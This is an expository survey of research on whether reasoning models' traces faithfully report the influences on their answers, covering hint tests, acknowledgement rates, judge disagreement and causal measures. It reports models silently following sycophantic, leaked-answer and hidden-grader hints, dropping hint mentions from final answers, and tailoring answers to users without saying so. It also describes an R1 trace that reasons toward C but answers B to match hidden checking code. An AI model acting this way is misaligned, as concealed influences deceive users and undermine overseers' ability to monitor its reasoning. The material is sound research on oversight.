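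Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test measured output length. At about 10 tokens per move, a full list of moves for n disks takes 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. The experiment's limit of 64,000 tokens was therefore enough for twelve disks (40,950 tokens) but not thirteen (81,910). But most models failed before nine disks, and eight disks need only 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and argued that models choose to stop early, citing a replication in which one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

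Early stopping doesn't explain wrong moves. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first illegal or mistaken move with eight disks typically comes around move 40 or 50. Small slips could produce such failures even when a model is following the right method. If each move has a 2 percent chance of error, the first error comes at about move 50 on average, and the model completes all 255 moves less than 1 percent of the time. A constant error rate is too simple, however, because it would allow only about 53 percent success on the 31 moves for five disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect.

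Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. Writing the program shows that a model knows the algorithm, but not that it can write out all 32,767 moves itself. If the models already knew the algorithm, the hint gave them no new idea and they still had to write every move, so it is unsurprising that their results didn't improve. This also fits the Apple team's view that the weakness lies in execution.

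To answer the objection that this algorithm is too familiar, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less common puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap places along a line. The supplied algorithm didn't help there either. But it tells the model to try each possible move and go back after a dead end, so the model still has to search. A procedure that determines each move without search would have better tested whether models can follow given steps.

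Another puzzle, River Crossing, had a different flaw. Pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, and the original experiment included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Lawsen and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) both criticize including unsolvable versions. A model that correctly called them unsolvable would have scored zero. The Apple researchers later dropped these versions, and point out that most models already failed with three pairs, a version that takes 11 moves to solve.

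## Hints that supply an answer, and whether the trace mentions them

A model can copy the answer from a hint, such as the coach's 360, without solving the problem. If the hint changed the model's answer, a complete trace would mention it, so researchers use these hints to test how much a trace leaves out.

### The procedure

Suppose the James problem has four options: 180, 360, 540 and 900 meters. The test has four steps:

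1. Ask the question plainly. The model picks 540.
2. Ask it again with a hint toward a different option, such as the coach's remark that the answer is 360.
3. Keep the case only if the model now picks 360.
4. Read the second trace and decide whether it acknowledges the hint.

The result is an acknowledgement rate, which many papers call a faithfulness rate:

acknowledgement rate = switches to the hinted option with acknowledgement / all switches to the hinted option

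The acknowledgement rate, the share of followed hints that a model mentions, doesn't measure how often the model follows hints. A model that follows 5 hints in 100 and never mentions them scores 0 percent. A model that follows 60 and mentions half of them scores 50 percent, although it followed 30 hints without mentioning them and the first model only 5. A fair comparison needs both the acknowledgement rate and the rate of following hints.

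### Six standard hints

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, set the pattern for these tests. It used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA and six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six types but changed the wording. In this table, the hinted option is B.

| Type | Anthropic's version | Young's version |
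|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user leans toward B and asks for the model's view | A Stanford professor believes the answer is B |
| Consistency | A scripted earlier reply, presented as the model's own, gives B | The prompt states that the model chose B in an earlier conversation |
| Visual pattern | A black square marks the right option in ten solved examples, then marks B in the real question | The options are reordered so that the hinted one comes first |
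| Metadata | Tags before the question list B as the answer | Tags list B in an answer key |
| Grader | A piece of checking code, labeled as hidden, accepts only B | A sentence explains that the automated grader expects B |
| Unethical information | The model has gained unauthorized access, the answer is B, and it may choose whether to use this | Unauthorized access to the answer key has shown that B is correct |

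Young groups the sycophancy and consistency hints as social pressure, and the grader and unethical hints as rule-breaking. The visual pattern hardly counts as a hint because it adds no text that a trace could mention. It produced only 186 switches, and Young left them out of the acknowledgement rates.

### Switches that would have happened anyway

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some switches to the hinted option have nothing to do with the hint. Switches to the unhinted options give an estimate of how many. Suppose that 30 percent of answers switch to the hinted option and 10 percent switch to the two other options combined, an average of 5 percent each. Chance would then account for about 5 of the 30 percentage points, and the hint for the other 25.

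With n options, p for the share that switches to the hinted option, and q for the share that switches to all the others together, the estimate is

switches caused by the hint = p − q / (n − 2)

The 2 stands for the hinted option and the model's original answer. The correction matters because a trace can't be expected to mention an influence that wasn't there. If the trace mentions the hint in 12 of the 30 points, the raw rate is 12/30, or 40 percent. Dividing 12 by the 25 points that the hint caused gives 48 percent.

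The calculation assumes that answer changes not caused by the hint are spread evenly over the options. This is reasonable when the hint is wrong, but not when it is right, because a model that missed a question once has a fair chance of getting it right on a second try.

### From two models to twelve

Young reports that in the Anthropic study, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. In March 2026, Young published a test of 12 open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download) from nine families. The models answered 300 MMLU questions and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, first without a hint and then with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong option.

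Models switched to the hinted option in about 29 percent of hinted runs. MiniMax-M2.5 was the least susceptible, at 20.2 percent, and Qwen3.5-27B the most, at 44.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7 percent of the traces from the 10,276 switches caused by the five text hints. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

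Size explains little of this spread. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B have the same number of parameters but scored 56.3 and 81.0 percent. In the two families with both an older and a newer model, the newer one scored higher: DeepSeek rose from 74.8 to 89.9 percent and Qwen from 56.3 to 68.3. Young concludes that training matters more than scale. That may be right, but the models also differ in data, architecture and age, and two pairs are not enough to separate the effects of these differences from those of training method.

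How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. By Sonnet's judgments, models acknowledged consistency hints least (35.5 percent), then sycophancy hints (53.9 percent), and the rule-breaking hints most (77.7 and 79.4 percent). Qwen3.5-27B, for example, acknowledged 96.4 percent of the grader hints it followed but only 24.2 percent of the sycophancy hints. Young suggests that training encourages models to flag ethical violations, while admitting deference to an expert conflicts with their training to reason independently. The data can't confirm either explanation, and the ranking of hint types depends on the judge.

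None of these rates are corrected for chance. Young ran the models at temperature zero, which is meant to give the same output each time, but the output of hosted models can still vary.

### The hint in the trace and in the final answer

Young also searched for telltale words such as "professor" or "grader", separately in the trace and in the final answer shown to the user. Across the 12 models, they appeared in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of final answers. The table shows the eight models with individually reported figures.

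| Model | Hint words in trace | Hint words in final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Young describes the difference as systematic suppression and compares it to models that behave differently when watched. The brevity of the final answers could also explain it. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply consisting of a letter and a sentence of justification has little room to mention a professor's hint. Showing suppression would require comparing final answers of similar length, or asking the models afterwards what had influenced them.

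Either way, a reader will find most of the hints in GPT-OSS-120B's traces and none in its final answers. However, keyword matching is crude because it counts a trace that mentions the professor in passing the same as one that defers to the professor's opinion.

### Right hints and wrong hints

A 2026 replication tested ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six open-weight reasoning models. It used MMLU and GPQA questions with Anthropic's six hints, and separated hints that gave the right answer from hints that gave a wrong one. People designed the experiments, and an automated research system ran them. The author estimated that the basic conclusions had about an 85 percent chance of being accurate.

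All thirty models sometimes followed wrong hints, but less often than right ones. Every model was more likely to acknowledge the hint when it followed a wrong one than when it followed a right one, with a median difference of about 34 percentage points.

One plausible reason is that a wrong hint points to a different option than the model's own work does, and the trace has to get from one to the other. A right hint can lead the model to an argument that does support the answer, so the trace reads well without mentioning the hint.

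The comparison has two weaknesses, both in the results for right hints. First, a right hint can change an answer only if the model got the question wrong without it, which left between 14 and 63 MMLU questions for most models. Second, the models would have corrected some of these answers without the hint, but the test counts those corrections as silent use of it. Asked again with no hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 15 percent of its missed questions right, and Claude Opus 4.1 got about 31 percent.

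The replication tested this by running each missed question five times in total without a hint and dropping every question that the model ever got right, which removed about 41 percent of the data. The median difference fell from 34 to 19 points but remained in all thirty models. So recoveries explain a good part of the effect, but apparently not all of it.

The GPT and Gemini models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 expose only a summary of their reasoning, so the test can't examine the full trace. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely acknowledged them, whereas GPT-5 acknowledged them fairly often. Acknowledgment may have declined, or the summaries may omit acknowledgments that the full traces contain. Comparing right and wrong hints within one model is safer than comparing models, provided that its summaries are equally likely to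 omit acknowledgments of either kind.

In the replication, DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong hints far less often than the Anthropic study had reported, and acknowledged them far more often. A rerun of part of the test through a second hosting company, meant to rule out a faulty copy of the model, gave matching results for every hint type. The difference in acknowledgement may come from the judge, but the difference in how often R1 followed the hints has no known explanation.

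### Whether the test stopped working

Anthropic had meanwhile abandoned such tests for its own models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report that accompanied the model in May 2025, the company reported that the model used clues in the prompt much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly ever. In the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, it reported that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness, because its best earlier tests relied on subtle misbehavior that it no longer regularly saw in recent models.

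Anthropic still expected Sonnet 4.5's reasoning to be reasonably faithful, because its staff had read training data and a limited set of audit transcripts, in which they found no clearly misleading reasoning. In the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (October 2025), the company repeated that it had no trusted metrics for faithfulness and added that it did not believe its safety case currently depended on it.

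The thirty-model replication contradicts the stated reason. Sonnet 4.5 did largely ignore wrong sycophancy hints, but it followed wrong black-square hints on 24 percent of eligible questions, and wrong hints in leaked grader code even more often. Newer Claude models follow hints less than the older models in Anthropic's study did, so the test needs more questions to collect the same number of switches, but that doesn't make it meaningless. The decline also isn't steady, since Fable 5 had the highest rate of following wrong hints among the ten Claude models.

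Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, has a section on monitorability, meaning how useful a trace is to someone watching for misbehavior. The section includes tests of whether the model can control what it writes in its reasoning. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, also includes a test of this control. Mythos 5.1 was among the best at it of the models Anthropic had tested, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Neither card has a section on reasoning faithfulness, and neither summary corrects the statements of 2025.

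### Hints without answer options

Multiple-choice questions show the right answer among the options even without a hint. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) instead used problems with free-form answers, with 100 each from AIME, MATH-500, GSM-Hard (a harder variant of GSM8K) and UniADILR (a set of logic problems). They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, neither of which is a reasoning model, and asked both to write out their steps.

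Some hints cited a professor. Others looked like a leaked line of restricted data that a research assistant should have deleted. The professor's hint either stated the answer or gave it as an arithmetic expression with two or four operators. For the James problem, a two-operator hint might be "500 + 50 − 10". The table shows AIME results for correct hints.

| Hint | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o acknowledged | Gemini accuracy | Gemini acknowledged |
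|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | – | 68.5% | – |
| Professor, plain answer | 47.9% | 4.2% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Professor, two operators | 25.5% | 14.3% | 75.3% | 78.1% |
| Professor, four operators | 24.4% | 13.0% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Leak, plain answer | 70.8% | 3.1% | 92.5% | 5.7% |

The acknowledgement rates here cover all responses in the required format, including those in which the hint made no difference. Gemini could already solve most of these problems, so its 0.0 percent rate is weaker evidence of unacknowledged hint use than it seems. GPT-4o's result with the leak is stronger evidence, because accuracy rose by 53 points while only 3 percent of responses mentioned the leak. Unless the leak also helped the model solve problems itself, about half of its responses must have used the leaked answer without mentioning it.

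Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that complex hints push models to put their reliance into words, but the AIME figures may have a more mechanical explanation. A model that uses an expression has to evaluate it, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, counted any engagement with the hint as acknowledgement. Gemini therefore often mentioned the expressions even though they raised its accuracy only a little, whereas it gained a lot from the plain answers without mentioning them.

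They also conclude that models are more likely to acknowledge a hint openly when it comes from a professor, and to hide their use of it when it is presented as a leak. This holds on the logic problems, where acknowledgement rates were 17 to 47 percent for the professor hints and 1 to 3 percent for the leaked ones. On AIME, when the hints plainly gave the correct answer, GPT-4o's rates were nearly equal, and Gemini acknowledged the leaked hints slightly more often.

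Wrong hints lowered accuracy less than correct hints raised it, with one large exception in Gemini's accuracy on GSM-Hard, which fell from 68 to 45 percent. The researchers made wrong hints by multiplying the true answer by a random factor from 0.1 to 10 and adding or subtracting up to 100. AIME answers never exceed 999, so this procedure can produce hints that a careful solver would immediately reject.

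Many of Gemini's responses to wrong hints also broke the required format. On AIME, only 35 of 100 were usable when the professor gave a plain wrong answer, so the reported acknowledgement rate of 25.7 percent is just nine responses. The study reports accuracy but not how often a model adopted the wrong number, so readers can't tell whether a model was misled by the hint or failed on its own.

### Where the cue appears

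In all these tests the hint sits in the prompt. An AI agent that reads email or searches files receives much of its information from tools instead. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this changes what the trace mentions. (The first author also led the study of long reasoning and distractors.)

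Their cues reveal a preference rather than a correct answer. In one scenario, the question concerns a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue appears either in the user's message or in a tool's output, and its text is the same in either place. It is either a short summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer the same preference.

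The researchers also set a stricter standard than a mention. A trace can name the user's politics once and then argue for the matching side without ever recording a decision to do so. They count only traces that state an intention to tailor the answer. Two rates combine into a third:

unverbalized adoption = following rate × (1 − verbalized commitment rate)

If half of the answers follow the preference, and the intention appears in the trace for 40 percent of those, unverbalized adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent of all cases.

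All 15 open-weight models, from 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, stated an intention to follow the cue less often when it came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often for raw material than for a summary. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also followed cues without saying so more often when the cue came from a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. OLMo's rate of doing this stayed low despite its large gap, because it rarely followed tool cues.

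Models might mention raw material less often in their traces because it is harder to read. As a test, 11 of the models rated how clearly each cue revealed the preference. Among cues rated equally clear, summaries were still mentioned more often than raw material, by 13 to 14 points.

Chance matches may explain part of the gaps. Each question has two sides, so a model that takes a stance for some other reason will sometimes match the user's side, and it will have no intention of following the cue to mention in its trace. The researchers excluded cases in which the model took a firm position without the cue, but their formulas do not subtract chance matches as the multiple-choice correction does. Answers followed the preference 58 percent of the time for summaries from the user and 43 percent for raw material from a tool. If the raw material has less influence, chance matches make up a larger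 share of the answers that seem to follow it, which by itself lowers the verbalized commitment rate.

Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between user and tool in seven models and widened it in four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models silently adopted cues from the user more often, which is no improvement. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

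Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna read whole transcripts and rate how far each answer was tailored to the user. It scored 0.71 to 0.73 at telling tailored answers from others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the trace as well as the final answer raised the score by at most 0.02.

### How far the rates depend on the judge

DeepSeek-R1 has now appeared with acknowledgement rates of 39 and 74.8 percent. In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, adds a third: 94.8 percent. The last two come from the same responses. Young graded all 10,276 switches in three ways:

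- A list of 38 text patterns looks for phrases that refer to the hint. It found an acknowledgement in 74.4 percent of cases.
- A pipeline accepts every match from that list and sends the remaining traces to three language models, which vote. It reached 82.6 percent.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the model relied on the hint for its answer. It reached 69.7 percent.

The first figure, 74.4 percent, doesn't match Young's pattern-matching rates for the five hint types, which average about 82 percent, so one set of numbers must contain an error. The figures for the pipeline and for Sonnet are consistent.

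This table compares those two. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Hint | Cases | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

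For sycophancy, the pipeline classified 97.3 percent of traces as acknowledging the hint, and Sonnet classified 53.9 percent that way. They agreed on 56.5 percent of cases, barely more than the 53.7 percent expected if each had assigned labels at random at those rates. In 883 cases only the pipeline found an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did. Most of these traces evidently mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. Whether they count as acknowledging the hint depends on whether the test is meant to detect a mention of it or an admission of relying on it.

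Under the pipeline, models acknowledge sycophancy hints the most, which undermines the finding in *Lie to Me* that they are reluctant to acknowledge social pressure. The ranking of the models also changes with the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. These figures do not support Young's claim in *Lie to Me* that relative rankings stay stable across the two methods.

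These cases have no human labels, so nobody can tell which method makes fewer mistakes. The pipeline's voting models also received only the first 4,000 characters of a trace, roughly 1,000 tokens. OLMo-3-7B's median trace had 3,818 tokens, so an acknowledgement near the end of such a trace would not have been in the text they received.

The thirty-model replication also found that the acknowledgement rate depends on the judge. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, identified far fewer acknowledgements in R1's traces than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 did, and its rate was close to the Anthropic study's 39 percent. Much of the gap between that figure and the later ones may therefore come from the choice of judge.

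One disputed trace concerns an 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin. R1 repeatedly concluded that the right step was to respect her refusal, option C. It also noted several times that the hidden checking code accepted only B, wrote that it would go with that, and answered B. Its final explanation defends B on medical and legal grounds and doesn't mention the code. Opus 4.8 counted the trace as acknowledging the hint. Claude 3 Opus did not, because it judged that R1 had argued against the hint and settled on C, although R1's final answer was B.

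The older judge was plainly wrong there, but other disputes depend on what counts as relying on the hint. On a contract law question, R1 worked out the correct answer and then wrote that the metadata confirmed it. Claude 3 Opus counted this as reliance, while Opus 4.8 judged that R1 would have reached the answer anyway.

Comparisons made with a single judge are more reliable than the rates themselves. In the thirty-model replication, models still acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones when any mention counted, though the median difference shrank from 34 to 21 points. Gema and colleagues regraded all their transcripts with GPT-5.6-Luna in place of Claude Haiku 4.5. With the new judge, the number of stated intentions rose for every model and some rankings changed, but the main differences between user and tool, and between summary and raw material, remained.

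## What it means when a trace leaves a hint out

Some traces never mention a hint that changed the answer, whichever judge counts the acknowledgements. Researchers often conclude that such a trace is unfaithful. Suppose the coach's remark changes a model's answer to the James problem from 540 to 360, and the trace doesn't mention the remark. By this reasoning, the trace is unfaithful because a faithful one would reflect what produced the answer. Anthropic drew this conclusion from its own hint tests in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025).

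The conclusion depends on whether "reflects" means that the written steps really led to the answer or that the trace lists every influence that mattered. Two different kinds of trace can leave out the coach. In one, the steps correctly reach 540, but the model answers 360 anyway, so the remark must have affected the answer without passing through the written steps. In the other, the steps add 3 and 3 and multiply by 60 to get 360, so they lead to the answer but omit the coach's influence on it. A test that only checks whether the trace mentions the coach scores both the same.

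### Omission as incompleteness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A language model does many computations at once, while a trace is a single line of text, so any trace has to compress the computation and leave some of it out. They argue only that omitting a hint doesn't prove a trace unfaithful, not that all traces are faithful. Their title answers *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), in which Fazl Barez and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Zaman and Srivastava also worry that developers will train models to mention planted hints, which is easier than getting them to reveal what drives their decisions.

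Part of the dispute is about what "unfaithfulness" means. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also calls leaving out a hint "incompleteness", but counts it as one type of unfaithfulness.

Zaman and Srivastava ran three tests to support their view, mainly on three small models without reasoning training. The questions came from ARC-Easy, OpenbookQA and StrategyQA, which need a few steps of everyday or scientific knowledge. They used three of the standard hints: the professor, the metadata and the black squares. By the usual standard, the models failed to acknowledge the hint in about 80 percent or more of their switches to the professor's answer, and in nearly all of their switches to the answers given by the other two hints. Zaman and Srivastava repeated parts of the work on Llama-3.3-70B and on one reasoning model, Qwen3-32B.

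### Does the answer depend on the trace?

The first test used two other measures of faithfulness to score only the traces that did not acknowledge the hint. One, from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. The other retrains the model to forget a single step and checks whether this changes the answer it gives without a trace. A trace passes if forgetting any one of its steps changes that answer. The table shows the share of these traces that passed, for the professor hint.

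| Model | Measure | ARC-Easy | OpenbookQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Dots | 39% | 30% | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Forgetting | 65% | 94% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Dots | 45% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Forgetting | 34% | 13% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Dots | – | 56% | 12% |

The results vary too much to support a general claim that traces are faithful or unfaithful. On StrategyQA, none of Gemma's 83 traces mentioned the hint, and none had a detectable effect on the answer.

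The forgetting measure is also generous. The researchers chose a retraining strength that left at least 95 percent of unrelated answers unchanged. If each retraining had a 5 percent chance of changing an answer by accident, a trace with five steps would pass by accident 23 percent of the time. That could explain some of the lower figures in the table, but not 84 or 94 percent.

Passing both measures shows that the answer depended on the written steps, but not that a reader would learn from them why the model gave that answer. For example, the trace that adds 3 and 3 could pass both without mentioning the coach.

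### A measure that pointed the wrong way

Dependence on the trace may even be a bad sign. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared automatic measures with human judgments of individual traces. They used FaithCoT-Bench, a set of 1,304 traces from four models that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. One standard measure removes each step in turn and averages the effect on the probability of the answer:

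score = (1/T) × Σ |P(answer | whole trace) − P(answer | trace without step i)|

T is the number of steps. A high score means the answer depends heavily on the steps, which the measure treats as a sign of faithfulness. If the measure worked, faithful traces would usually score higher than unfaithful ones. In random pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful trace, drawn from the two models with stored scores, the faithful trace scored higher only 34.9 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Among traces with correct answers, the figure was 33.3 percent.

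Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem doesn't need every step. If someone deletes "3 times 3 is 9" from a sound solution to the James problem, the model can work it out again and still answer 540. It can't recover 360 this way from a trace that justifies that answer, so deleting "3 plus 3 is 6" makes 360 much less likely. The measure therefore scores the justification higher than the sound solution.

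The researchers also collected traces in which a model first got a problem wrong, then switched to a correct hinted answer without mentioning the hint. These traces showed the same reversal, tending to score higher than genuine solutions. This is limited confirmation, because the genuine solutions came from problems the model could already solve, where deletions should matter less. The model also solved 59 percent of the hinted problems on another try without a hint, so the hint may not have caused some of the switches.

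The "two regimes" of the title are correct and incorrect answers. About 69 percent of the traces that people labeled unfaithful ended in a wrong answer, and on wrong answers none of the automatic measures did detectably better than chance. GPT-4o-mini, which read the whole trace, did better. It ranked random pairs of traces correctly 83 percent of the time when the answers were correct and 68 percent when they were wrong. The human annotators could probably see whether an answer was right, and may have judged wrong answers more harshly.

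Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found a similar reversal when they compared two reasoning models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4 percent of the time and R1-Distill-14B 54.3 percent. But hiding the trace changed Qwen's answers less, so a measure based on that change ranked the models in the wrong order. These findings weaken the first of Zaman and Srivastava's tests, because a trace that passes by influencing the answer may do so by justifying the hinted answer.

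### More attempts: faithful@k

Zaman and Srivastava's next test asks whether a model that omits the hint in one trace mentions it in another. They reason that further attempts should bring out a mention if the trace was merely incomplete, but not if it was truly unfaithful. They generated 128 responses to each question and calculated

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that acknowledge the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The result is the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen traces acknowledges the hint, averaged over the questions.

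Suppose 16 responses switch to 360 and 2 of them mention the coach. With k = 1, the score is 1 − 14/16, or 0.125. With k = 4, there are 1,820 ways to choose four traces, and 1,001 of them contain no mention, so the score is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 0.45. With k = 8, it is 0.77. The model's behavior is the same in all three cases, and a single trace still has only a one-in-eight chance of mentioning the coach.

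For the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. More attempts made little difference in these models for the metadata and black-square hints. The reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, improved with more attempts for all three hints, but most for the professor hint.

One concern is that the score rises with k whenever the rate of acknowledgement is above zero. Gemma acknowledged the professor in about 19 percent of switches when it answered each question once. If every attempt had that chance, 16 attempts would produce at least one acknowledgement 97 percent of the time. Occasional acknowledgement is therefore enough to explain the observed rise to nearly 0.9.

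Zaman and Srivastava reply that random acknowledgement would produce similar growth for every type of hint. The line for the professor hint rises steeply while the others stay nearly flat, and they take this as evidence that the type of hint determines whether a model can acknowledge it at all. But the lines differ because their starting rates differ, and a very low rate also produces a nearly flat line. Gemma acknowledged the metadata in 10 of 2,282 switches on ARC-Easy, and at that rate 16 attempts would raise the score only to about 0.07.

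The abstract also attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but this experiment didn't test that, because it gave the models more attempts rather than more tokens per attempt. In Anthropic's results, the traces that left out a hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, which is evidence against this explanation.

The judge model, gpt-oss-20b, was also unreliable at detecting acknowledgements. When the researchers labeled 100 traces by hand, the judge's labels matched theirs on 80. But only 36 percent of the acknowledgements it flagged were real (its precision), and it flagged only 31 percent of the real ones (its recall). These figures fit a sample with 16 real acknowledgements, of which the judge flagged 5, along with 9 false ones. Labeling every trace as having no acknowledgement would have matched the researchers' labels on 84 traces.

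The researchers repeated the tests with dots and forgetting on traces that contained no words from the hint, and the overall results held. That check doesn't correct for the judge's false reports in faithful@k, which counts the acknowledgements the judge reports. The judge made nine false reports among 84 traces, or about 11 percent, and at that rate a model that never acknowledged a hint would score 0.84 at k = 16. The flat lines for the other hints suggest that false reports were rare there, but they may have been common for the professor hint, because a trace can easily mention the professor without relying on him.

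Even with a perfect judge, faithful@k would measure what a model can write rather than what a reader usually gets. It could still help a developer who doubts an answer and can run the question 16 times.

### Direct and indirect effects

The strongest of the three tests mixes questions and traces. Causal mediation analysis separates the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that doesn't. Here the cause is the hint and the intermediate step is the trace. The researchers collected a trace written without the hint and one written with it, then measured how likely the model was to give the hinted answer after different combinations:

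direct effect = P(hinted question, plain trace) − P(plain question, plain trace)

indirect effect = P(plain question, hinted trace) − P(plain question, plain trace)

With invented numbers for the James problem, the calculation might look like this:

| Question | Trace written | Probability of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the coach | Without the coach | 0.05 |
| With the coach | Without the coach | 0.25 |
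| Without the coach | With the coach | 0.45 |

The direct effect is 0.20, because the coach's remark raises the probability of 360 by that much even when the trace calculates 540. The indirect effect is 0.40, because the trace that adds 3 and 3 raises the probability of 360 by that much even when the question no longer mentions the coach.

In the three small models, traces that never mentioned the professor still carried some of the hint's influence (an indirect effect) on every question set. Gemma's direct effect was larger than its indirect effect on two of the three sets, while Llama-3-8B's indirect effect was larger on two. The direct effect was usually larger for metadata hints and the indirect effect for black squares.

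The results differed for the reasoning model, Qwen3-32B. For metadata hints, its indirect effect was negative on both question sets tested, so the traces made the hinted answer less likely, and any pull toward that answer had to bypass them. For the professor hint on OpenbookQA, the researchers had no traces to analyze because every one of Qwen's traces contained words from the hint. Their judge had nevertheless marked 55 of 84 switches in that setting as unacknowledged.

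An indirect effect shows that the trace influences the answer, but the model may still be arguing toward an answer it already favors. Zaman and Srivastava give an example where the model, after seeing a hint, reinterprets an electrical path in its trace as a physical path that must stay clear. This step may well push the model toward the hinted answer, and a reader would conclude that the model doesn't understand circuits.

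Jia, Benton and Easley's definitions help to locate the disagreement. They require a faithful trace to be sufficient (it determines the answer), necessary (changing it changes the answer) and complete. They define completeness as

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

which means that once we know the trace C, the prompt P tells us almost nothing more about the answer A. They describe an unmentioned hint as a typical failure of completeness. That fits the trace that works out 540 before the model answers 360. But the trace that adds 3 and 3 already determines the answer 360, so it can be complete by this formula without containing a word about the coach. Completeness in this sense requires the hint's influence to pass through the trace, which is not the same as telling the reader about the hint.

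Evidence from inside models also suggests that traces normally leave some things out. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a trace. Removing these features lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing random ones. In a case study, some of the features that mattered corresponded to concepts the trace never mentioned.

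### Hints placed inside the trace

The tests so far put the hint in the question, but Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put it in the trace. They asked three reasoning models for lists that almost always include a particular entry, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the trace, written as if it were the model's own, with an instruction to leave Einstein out and a reason for doing so. The reason was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups have misused his name). Afterward they asked the model why Einstein was missing.

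The table gives averages over 50 such questions. "Disclosed" is the share of explanations that gave the inserted reason as the model's own.

| Model | Listed the entry, no insertion | Listed, extreme reason | Listed, plausible reason | Disclosed, extreme reason | Disclosed, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
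| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

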